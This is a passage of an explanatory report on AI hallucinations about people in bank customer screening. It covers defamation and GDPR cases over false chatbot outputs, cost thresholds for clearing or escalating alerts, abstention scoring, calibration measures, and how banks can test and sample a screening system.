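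A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that ChatGPT had warned users it could be inaccurate and that the journalist admitted he had not believed the accusation. The court also found no fault and no recoverable damages. On negligence, Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI, says it persuaded the court that the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and takes great care to warn users about those that remain. The court rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for its model's hallucinations. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the ruling as implying that taking any steps against hallucination rules out actual malice, which would be a very generous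 standard for defendants.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, has had more success so far in his Delaware case. He sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google did not argue that any of them was true. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge had to accept the allegations and ask only whether Starbuck could possibly win, so the ruling does not decide whether Google is liable.

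| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the ruling | after both sides had gathered evidence | before either side had to produce evidence |
| Did the reader believe the claim? | no, and this counted against Walters | Delaware law does not require it |
| Warnings about errors | helped OpenAI win | the judge left them for later |
| Earlier complaints to the company | no evidence that OpenAI knew this output would probably be false | Starbuck says he notified Google repeatedly |
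| Result | OpenAI won | the case continues |

Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from Google's AI, which he says told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google objected that he can't call the system unreliable and then rely on it. The judge called the bias theory "sensational" but declined to rule it out before anyone had examined how the system works (Claims Journal, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this use of a chatbot's output as a new way of trying to prove actual malice. The output deserves little weight as evidence because models readily invent specific numbers and accept premises in questions, and a chatbot would not normally have access to a count of its own false answers.

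Starbuck's notices to Google are much stronger. He wrote on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements. If he can prove that the responsible people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing, he won't need the chatbot's confession. The judge noted that he must ultimately prove those people's state of mind, since a company's general knowledge is not enough.

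James Keene's case against Google, in a federal court in Illinois, also depends partly on notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He describes himself as a former FBI operative, and a television series dramatised his story. He says the false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. A judge let part of the case proceed that month, but Keene has not yet proved the allegations. If the summaries did include this claim, the error may have come from confusing Keene with a criminal in his story, much as a model might describe the whistleblower Anton Velichkin as the brother who went to prison.

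None of these cases involves a bank, and it is uncertain how far Walters would apply to one. A compliance analyst, like the journalist in Walters, may know that models make mistakes. But if the bank refuses the customer anyway, the refusal suggests that somebody believed the claim, and it gives the customer a loss to point to. If the bank then sent the report to another institution, it would itself be communicating the accusation, although some legal privileges may protect it.

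### German courts and the platform's own words

German courts have been more willing to attribute a model's statements to the company that offers it. On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction in a case about Google's AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

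The answer was therefore a conflation, like the report that merges the dental technician with the convicted purchasing manager. Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites and that users could follow the links. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) rejected both arguments. The overview had its own wording and structure, and the connection it made appeared on none of the linked pages. It was also complete in itself, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The court added that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check it against every link.

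German law treats ordinary search engines more leniently because they can't investigate every page they list and the web would be hard to use without them. The court thought neither reason applied to AI overviews. PPC Land's *Google Loses Host Privilege for AI Overviews on Three Grounds in Munich* explains that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting their authors, and that people can search the web without overviews. The publishers also could not sue the linked websites over an accusation those websites had never made, so nobody would be responsible if Google were not.

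The injunction carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach but doesn't award damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Correction can also be slow. The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process the email and referred them to a form. A search on 10 February still produced similar accusations. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business, so the system could evidently distinguish the two.

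*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Other German courts have reached related results, including a Hamburg court that held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false public claim that an association received government funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). But on 1 June the Berlin II Regional Court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own commercial communication. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach closer to how such searches work in practice. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not a false accusation of fraud against a named business, so the two rulings may be compatible.

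The decision closest to a bank's position concerns a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot told users that its two managing doctors were specialists, using titles they did not hold. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. The clinic had not built a language model to deceive anyone, but it had to answer for what the chatbot on its website told customers. The ruling is not final, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A consumer association brought the case to protect patients from flattering claims, so it doesn't establish that a customer could sue a bank over a damaging claim about them. It does suggest that a German court would be unlikely to accept a bank's defence that its software was to blame.

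### Holmen and the right to accurate data

A person can also rely on data-protection law, which doesn't require them to prove malice or a damaged reputation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations that decide how to use personal data must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. The Munich court did not apply the GDPR because the claimants were companies, but a private person in the same position could invoke it.

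Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The answer included his home town and the real number and sex of his children, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. These true details would make the answer more dangerous in a screening file, because a reviewer who checked them first might conclude that the model had found the right man and trust the rest.

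In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle and asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. A lawyer for noyb, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, argued that a small disclaimer can't excuse false information, which is nearly the opposite of the Georgia court's view in Walters. Breaches of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

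No authority has yet decided the complaint. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it. Poland's authority had already opened an investigation in 2023, after a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

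It is also unclear what correction would involve. ChatGPT no longer repeats the murder story, apparently because it now searches the web. But heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that in an earlier dispute, over a wrong birth date, OpenAI said it could only block certain prompts and could not correct the data. Blocking may leave the false association in the model, so a differently worded question could still produce the same claim.

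### The firm that relies on the claim

A bank that saves a model's answer has its own obligations under the GDPR, whatever happens to the model's developer. The bank decides why it collects the information and what to do with it, so it is responsible for the accuracy of the file. Velichkin can ask for a copy of his data and for available information about its source. He can have errors corrected, and the bank must normally pass the correction on to anyone to whom it disclosed the data. While the bank checks a disputed fact, he can ask it to restrict the use of that fact. (A separate EU rule on human intervention applies to some fully automated decisions.)

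These rights have limits. Anti-money-laundering law can prevent a bank from telling a customer about a suspicion, and customers can't dispute an entry they don't know exists. The bank might also argue that its file is accurate because it records only that a model "rated the risk at 0.9". That would be true, but the bank would still be using the rating to judge the man. A safer file would record which facts belong to which person and what evidence connects each fact to the customer.

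In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act puts the main duty of accuracy on the company that supplies the report. The act requires credit-reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", a phrase Cane also uses in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. A federal appeals court held in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010) that this duty covers OFAC alerts in credit reports. A firm that relies on such a report doesn't have to check its accuracy for the consumer's benefit. But if it turns a consumer down because of the report, it must say so, identify the agency, and explain the consumer's rights to a free copy and to dispute errors.

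If the bank's own model searches the web and writes the report for internal use, the bank generally isn't acting as a credit-reporting agency, so the duty of maximum possible accuracy doesn't apply. If the bank denies Velichkin consumer credit because of what the model found about his character or reputation, he has 60 days after learning of the refusal to make a written request for the nature of the information. This right covers only credit, so it wouldn't help him if the bank refused him an ordinary current account.

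| Who produced the false report | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells reports for credit decisions | it must keep personal data accurate, and so must the bank for its own copy | it must use reasonable procedures and investigate disputes; the bank must give notice of a refusal |
| The bank's own model, for internal use | the bank must keep the data accurate and correct errors | the bank generally has no such duty of accuracy, but must disclose the nature of the information on request if it denies consumer credit |
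| A public chatbot that an analyst consulted | the bank is responsible for what it saves; the developer's duty is at issue in the Holmen case | the customer may have a defamation claim against the developer, with the difficulties Walters met |

An American bank could therefore reduce its legal duties to a customer by having its own model write a report instead of buying one, even if the model's report were less accurate. The customer would also no longer receive the notice that tells him where the error came from. Velichkin could persuade a developer to correct its chatbot's answer about him and not know that a bank in Chicago had saved the old answer.

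## When should a model answer, abstain or escalate?

A screening system can clear an alert, send it to a person, or declare a match. The best choice depends on how likely the match is and how much harm each mistake would do. The real harms are uncertain, partly because the bank and the customer suffer different ones, so the figures here are invented. The method works with any other figures.

### The cheapest of three actions

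Suppose a missed match costs $100,000, a false match $5,000 and a human review $30. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers never make mistakes. If p is the probability that the customer is the listed person, the expected costs are:

- clear the alert: p × $100,000
- declare a match: (1 − p) × $5,000
- send it to a person: $30

If a human review costs 30, wrongly clearing someone costs 100,000 and wrongly declaring a match costs 5,000, the cheapest choice depends on p, the probability that the match is real. Clearing is cheaper than review when p is below 30 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0003. Declaring a match is cheaper than review when 1 − p is below 30 ÷ 5,000 = 0.006, so p must be above 0.994. A person should review every case in between.

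C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out a rule of this kind in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which later work such as *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites. Chow's machine declines to name a character when its best guess is not probable enough. This is called the reject option. In the basic version all errors are equally bad, so for a yes-or-no question the thresholds for answering yes and no are symmetrical. For example, if declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the machine only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value.

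Screening needs unequal limits because a missed match costs much more than a false one. (Fellegi and Sunter's rule also leaves a middle region for people to review, but its user chooses error rates instead of costs.)

The earlier calculations with names and birth dates show how many alerts would be too uncertain either to clear or to declare a match. For a name that one person in 10,000 has, a conflicting birth date left a match probability of 0.000285, just low enough to clear the alert. An agreeing date gave 0.995, just high enough to declare a match. If the list gave only a birth year, or no date, the alert would go to a person. For a one-in-a-million name, even a conflicting date left a probability of 0.028, over 90 times the limit for clearing.

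Changing one cost at a time moves the limits as follows:

| What changes | Clear if p is below | Declare a match if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0003 | 0.994 |
| A missed match costs $1 million | 0.00003 | 0.994 |
| A missed match costs $10,000 | 0.003 | 0.994 |
| A false match costs $50,000 | 0.0003 | 0.9994 |
| A false match costs $200 | 0.0003 | 0.85 |
| A review costs $300 | 0.003 | 0.94 |

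The $10,000 row might suit a PEP check, where a miss usually does less immediate damage. The $200 row describes a bank that counts only its own lost profit on Velichkin's account. That bank would refuse people with up to a 15% chance of being innocent.

Real reviewers sometimes miss true matches. If they miss one in 100, sending an alert to a person costs $30 + p × $1,000. The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls from 0.994 to 0.83 because a reviewer might wrongly clear a near-certain match. The four-eye review that some firms already use, in which a second person also reads each alert, is a better response than refusing more customers. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, the upper limit rises back to about 0.986, even though review costs twice as much.

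The law may also rule out some automatic decisions. Huyut notes that from July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering rules will require "meaningful human intervention" when an AI system's output leads a firm to accept, refuse or keep a customer. A European bank's model could then recommend treating an alert as a match, but could not refuse the customer on its own. It is less clear whether clearing an alert counts as such a decision.

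### A scoring rule that rewards "I don't know"

The same reasoning applies when an analyst asks a model a factual question, such as whether Velichkin held public office in 2017. Ordinary tests reward guessing, so Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how much a wrong answer costs. It gets one point for a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and gets zero for "I don't know". If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

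p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model gets the best score by answering only when its confidence is above t.

| Required confidence (t) | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.994 | 166 |
| 0.9997 | 3,332 |

(The 2025 paper prints 2 instead of 3 for a threshold of 0.75, which is a slip.)

The last two rows give the limits for declaring a match and for clearing an alert. Compared with paying for a review, clearing an alert correctly saves $30 and clearing it wrongly loses $99,970, 3,332 times as much. The scoring rule is therefore equivalent to the cost rule, but in different units. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the general formula for the required confidence, which is (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) ÷ (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer).

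*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but no information about when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the short, hard questions of SimpleQA. They offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

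Smaller models may barely respond to the abstention threshold they are given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

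One version was also inconsistent on 40% of the items, for example declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one. The models hardly used the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right.

The exact wording of the prompt matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt written for GPT-4o and abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. Of 20 rewordings tested, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

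Training might make models follow a stated confidence threshold, but the evidence is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any threshold a user states, and reports that an earlier attempt left hallucination rates almost unchanged across thresholds. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered over 93%. A bank's prompt could easily contain a similar instruction.

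It is safer to have ordinary software compare a confidence score with the threshold, because software applies the threshold consistently. In Moon's test, this method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It still needs a confidence score that accurately reflects how likely an answer is to be correct.

### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A model's match probabilities can be checked in the same way. Here are ten invented alerts:

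| Alert | Model's probability of a match | Same person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes |
| 2 | 90% | yes |
| 3 | 90% | no |
| 4 | 90% | yes |
| 5 | 90% | yes |
| 6 | 20% | no |
| 7 | 20% | yes |
| 8 | 20% | no |
| 9 | 20% | no |
| 10 | 20% | yes |

The model gave five alerts a 90% chance of being true matches. Four of them (80%) were, so its estimate was 10 points too high. It gave another five a 20% chance, and two of them (40%) were true matches, so that estimate was 20 points too low. The average of the two gaps, 15 points, is the expected calibration error. If the groups had different sizes, the larger one would count for more in the average.

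Comparing only the overall averages would be misleading. The model's average probability (55%) was only 5 points below the true share (60%) because the two errors partly cancelled out.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether a model can tell true matches from false ones. A model that gave every one of these alerts 60% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Researchers therefore also measure ranking, often with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true match gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten alerts contain 24 pairs of one true and one false match. The true match scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71.

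### Why 3 in 10,000 is so hard to measure

A bank that clears alerts with a match probability below 0.0003 needs the model's probabilities to be accurate near zero, and an average calibration error gives almost no information about that range. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues tested RoBERTa, an older language model, on several sets of paired records and found expected calibration errors from 0.0043 to 0.0552. Even 0.0043, excellent by ordinary standards, is about 14 times the bank's clearing limit.

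Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 alerts a 0.0003 probability of being a true match, but the true rate is 0.003. The gap of 0.0027 would barely show in the average. The bank would expect three listed people among those alerts but would clear 30. Those misses would cost $3 million, while reviewing all the alerts would have cost $300,000. To rule out such errors with 95% confidence, the bank would need to check about 10,000 alerts from that group and find no true match.

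Many confidence scores can't express very small probabilities. Models asked for a probability usually give one or two decimal places, so the smallest figure above zero is usually 0.01, and a stated zero could mean anything from one in 200 to impossible. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the model's probabilities for the first digit after "0." and uses them to weight an average of the midpoints 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The result can't exceed 0.95, so a bank that used it without adjustment would never reach the confidence needed to clear an alert or declare a match automatically.

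A calibrated score can also become badly wrong when the base rate changes. In OpenSanctions Pairs, 76.9% of the pairs were true matches, which is odds of about 3.3 to 1. Suppose a model gives a pair a 99% probability and is perfectly calibrated on that data. At a bank where one alert in 1,000 is true, the same evidence would mean a probability of only about 3%:

new odds = 99 × (0.001 ÷ 3.3) = 0.03

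This correction is easy, but it works only if true and false matches at the bank look like those in the test data, and they may not. Moon adjusted confidence scores using TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, then applied the same adjustment to PopQA questions chosen to range evenly from famous to obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered too often and did worse than if they had answered nothing. Adjusting on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made them too cautious. If a bank calibrates its model on well-known people, the model could likewise answer too often about the bank's customers.

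Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against using the rule with estimated scores. The 2018 paper describes an alternative that tries different pairs of limits on cases with known answers and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. This only requires the scores to put the cases in a sensible order. For screening, however, choosing the lower limit this way requires many true matches, and banks have very few.

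### Four sources of confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The percentages ranked right answers above wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But when they kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the confidence crossed a threshold of 80% for 4% to 9% of the answers.

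They also had DeepSeek write 100 claims about people from FActScore and rate its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones. Only five claims were contradicted, so the gap is uncertain, but 83% is much too high for false statements. Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases, whether they are right or wrong.

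Software can show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the words "true" and "false". Many commercial models don't reveal these numbers. Training can also distort them. GPT-4's were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In Moon's models, later training on people's preferences raised overconfidence by 9 points while accuracy stayed almost the same. It is unclear whether token probabilities are better than stated percentages. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which one performs better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers.

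A third approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This catches random guesses, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues asked each question three more times. Agreement, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, ranked answers much less well than stated percentages did. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight.

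*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reported better results for agreement on hard science questions with GPT-4.1-mini, but concluded that none of these signals was reliable enough on its own to decide when to abstain. Agreement would be particularly misleading for namesakes. If most of the training text about "Anton Velichkin" concerns the one who was arrested, a model may describe him every time, even when asked about someone else with that name.

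Conformal methods add a statistical guarantee to one of these scores. They use a set of cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a chosen limit. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, tested a new version on biographies of 682 FActScore subjects:

1. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 biographies of each person.
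2. GPT-4o gave each claim a confidence score, and the researchers multiplied the scores to get one for the whole biography.
3. GPT-5.4 compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article to find the false ones.
4. Using most of the people, the researchers chose a threshold at which few enough biographies contained a false claim, with a small safety margin.
5. For the remaining people, the system used only biographies above the threshold or said that it didn't know who the person was.

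The method met its accuracy target at every level tested. It doesn't need GPT-4o's scores to be calibrated, but poor scores would make the system abstain more often.

The guarantee holds only on average over people who resemble those in the calibration set, so it may not hold for a particular customer. FActScore's subjects all have Wikipedia pages, so it may also not hold for customers without one. Abstentions also count as correct. If the target is 90% and the system abstains on 60 people out of 100, 10 of the other 40 biographies can still contain a false claim, an error rate of 25% among the biographies that would be read.

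This problem is worse in screening because true matches are rare. If one alert in 1,000 is a true match, a system that clears every alert is wrong only 0.1% of the time, so it meets a guarantee of at most 1% errors. It would fail a 0.03% limit, but the safety margin in this method would then require at least 3,333 calibration cases, even if the system made no errors on them.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
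|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | one more number in the answer | nothing |
| Token probability | access to the model's internal numbers | nothing |
| Agreement | several more answers | nothing |
| Conformal method | a score from any of the above, and cases with known answers | an average error rate on similar cases |

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

A model can make very poor decisions even when its scores contain most of the information it needs. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Entity, Different Script* with 601 pairs of names from Wikidata. Each pair contained two names for one person, such as a usual name and a birth name or pseudonym. They wrote the names in Latin letters or in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi, and asked whether both belonged to the same person. To test for false matches, they also paired each person with someone else,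 usually of the same occupation.

When the question was in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected nearly all the false pairs in both scripts. In a smaller test with names in Malayalam, another Indian script, it answered "no" to almost every pair and recognised just 5.3% of the true ones. Yet the true pairs nearly always scored higher than the false ones (AUROC 0.925).

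The researchers then added one constant to every Devanagari score, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. They chose it on one set of pairs and tested it on another:

| | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| After adding a constant | 80.8% | 5.0% |

That single number closed 87% of the gap between the model's own decisions and those of a simple classifier that used its internal activity. Some of the problem remained because the model also ranked Devanagari names slightly less well than Latin ones.

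The right correction depends on the model. Gemma 2 2B had the opposite bias, accepting 92% of true Devanagari pairs in Marathi but also about 75% of false ones. The study's five models were all fairly small, with 2 to 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. A bank that screens names in several scripts should still check its threshold in each of them, because with one global setting it could miss that the model rejects nearly every true match in one script.

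Even with the corrected threshold, the cost rule can allow a bank to miss a large share of listed people when true matches are rare. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts with 10 true matches, and the corrected model has the same error rates on them. It would flag about 8 true matches and 500 false ones, leaving 2 listed people among roughly 9,500 other alerts. The probability that any one of those alerts is a true match is about 0.0002, below the limit of 0.0003, so under the rule the bank would clear them all and miss a fifth of the listed people. A bank or regulator that finds this unacceptable must believe that a missed match costs more than $100,000. If it cost $1 million, a person would have to read all 9,500 alerts.

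### The price of caution

The case for frequent abstention is that a review costs $30 and a miss costs thousands of times more. But those $30 add up. In Huyut's experiment, sending every alert to a senior reviewer would have meant checking 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, compared with 24.4 under the date rule. For 100,000 customers, that is 13,550 reviews instead of 2,440. At the 12 minutes per case that TikTok Pay's experts took, it would mean about 2,700 hours of work instead of 490. (A real bank would have fewer alerts per customer, because Huyut deliberately included many lookalikes.)

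Some escalations result from technical failures rather than anything about the customer. Huyut escalated any alert for which software could not read the model's reply, which is a sensible default. But in a pilot, GLM-5.3 gave a usable decision on only 59.3% of alerts because its reasoning used up the space for the answer, so Huyut dropped it. A bank that kept such a model would send about four in ten alerts to its staff because the replies were unusable.

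A model's judgment is worth the risk only if it saves enough work. Gemma escalated 0.4% of the innocent customers with an alert, compared with 18% for the date rule, but it wrongly cleared 1.5% of the listed people, while the date rule cleared none. At $30 per review and $100,000 per miss, Gemma would be cheaper if fewer than about one in 290 alerts were true matches. If the date rule escalated only 1% of innocent customers, as might happen where birth dates are complete, that threshold would fall to roughly one in 8,500. The date rule would then be cheaper at a rate of one true match per 1,000 alerts.

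A person with a common name may also have to wait for an account each time a system abstains, even if every reviewer eventually clears them. If this delay costs the customer $20, the total cost of a review is $50, and the limits move to 0.0005 and 0.99. The system would then clear more people, but it would also declare more matches without review, so a few namesakes would be refused instead of delayed. None of the studies discussed here measured how long namesakes wait.

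Long queues may also make reviewers less careful. When 999 alerts in 1,000 are false, a reviewer who clears everything is almost always right and gets little practice at recognising a true match. The FCA's example of analysts who skipped escalation to meet targets is consistent with this concern, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Sending more alerts to staff is not always safer, even if cost is not a constraint, because staff may miss more listed people when the queue is long. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff who read every alert miss 10 of 100 listed people. A model then removes most of the false alerts but wrongly clears two of the 100. If staff still miss 10% of the rest, about 12 people are missed in total. If the shorter queue helps staff cut their own miss rate to 2%, only about four are missed. With the model, the bank misses fewer listed people overall as long as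 the staff's miss rate falls below about 8%.

Often the best response to an uncertain alert is to get one more fact before involving a reviewer. For the customer whose common name matches the list and who has no birth date on file, p is 0.9%. Suppose that asking for the date would show a gap of more than five years from the listed one in about 80% of such cases, and that only one true match in 1,000 has a gap this large. After such an answer, the expected cost of clearing the customer is about $1.20, compared with $30 for a review. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about $23, including the customer's time, and Velichkin could answer in a minute.

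## How can such a system be tested and supervised?

The thresholds in the previous section help a bank only if it knows how often its own system makes each kind of mistake. It can't learn this from published error rates, because they come from other customers and often from older models. A bank can measure most of the errors with prepared cases whose answers it knows, and can then check a sample of the real alerts the system has cleared. Many firms also rely on a human reviewer to catch the model's mistakes, but experiments give mixed evidence on whether reviewers do.

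### Cases with known answers

A useful test set has separate groups, because each exposes a different error:

| Group | How to build it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Listed people | real list entries, with aliases, other transliterations, typing errors and small date discrepancies | missed matches, counted separately for the name search and the model |
| Namesakes | a listed name with a clearly conflicting birth date | false matches and needless escalations |
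| Invented people | plausible names that bring up no search results | how often the system writes a profile of nobody |
| Private people | volunteers with no public record, some with a well-known namesake | conflation and invented details |
| Leading questions | the same people, with and without a false premise in the question | false claims that the wording causes |

For an invented person, the system should report that it found nothing. A system that always reports this would pass the test, so the bank also needs to test it with some real officials and convicted criminals whom it ought to find.

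Private people are the most important test subjects, because they resemble the customers whom public tests leave out. Bank employees could volunteer to check reports about themselves for errors, as Monperrus did with biographies of himself. If a report says that a volunteer held an office that only a namesake has held, the system has merged the two people.

To test leading questions, an analyst asks about each person twice, once neutrally ("Does any record show that Anton Velichkin has a conviction?") and once in a way that assumes a conviction ("What sentence did Anton Velichkin receive?"). If 4 of 200 neutral questions and 30 of 200 leading ones produce a false accusation, the assumption accounts for about 26 of the 30.

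The bank should report each group's results separately, because a program that cleared every customer in Huyut's experiment would have been correct about 90% of the time.

The bank should also run a simple rule on the same cases, because a rule with a predictable result can expose faults in the test. In Huyut's pilot, the date rule should have missed nobody, but it missed 1.8% of the listed people. Huyut did not investigate, and found the faulty birth dates that had caused those misses only after the main experiment.

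The bank has to test the whole system as well as its parts. When Huyut added embeddings to the name search, the search found 22 more listed people, but the date rule escalated only two of them. This was mostly because the rule also cleared any alert with a low fuzzy-matching score, and fuzzy matching had failed to recognise these names. The embeddings therefore helped very little until someone changed the date rule.

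### How many cleared alerts to check

Prepared cases may not resemble real customers, so the bank should also draw cleared alerts at random and have experienced staff examine them. Suppose a share *p* of the cleared alerts are really true matches. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include no true match is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a sample with no true match rules out a share as high as *p* with 95% confidence. The limit follows from setting the two equal:

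(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If *n* checked alerts contain no true match, the share of true matches is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If they contain one, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Share to rule out | Alerts to check if none is a match | Alerts to check if one is a match | Hours of work if none is a match, at 12 minutes each |
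|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 600 |
| 0.03% | 10,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.003% | 100,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 |

The third row is the clearing limit of 0.0003 from the previous section. Even 10,000 alerts may be too few for some groups of customers. If 5% of the cleared alerts concern names transliterated from Arabic, the sample will contain about 500 of them, enough to show only that the share of true matches in that group is below 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the staff who check the sample recognise every true match. If they recognise only 90%, the bank needs about 11,000 alerts.

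A clean sample of this size is weak evidence about the share of *listed people* whom the system misses. If one alert in 1,000 is a true match, a system could clear 30% of the true matches and still meet the limit, since 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003. Prepared cases measure this share much better. If a system escalates all of 1,000 prepared listed people, its miss rate on such cases is below about 0.3%. A bank needs the random sample as well, because it contains real customers with all their odd spellings and missing dates.

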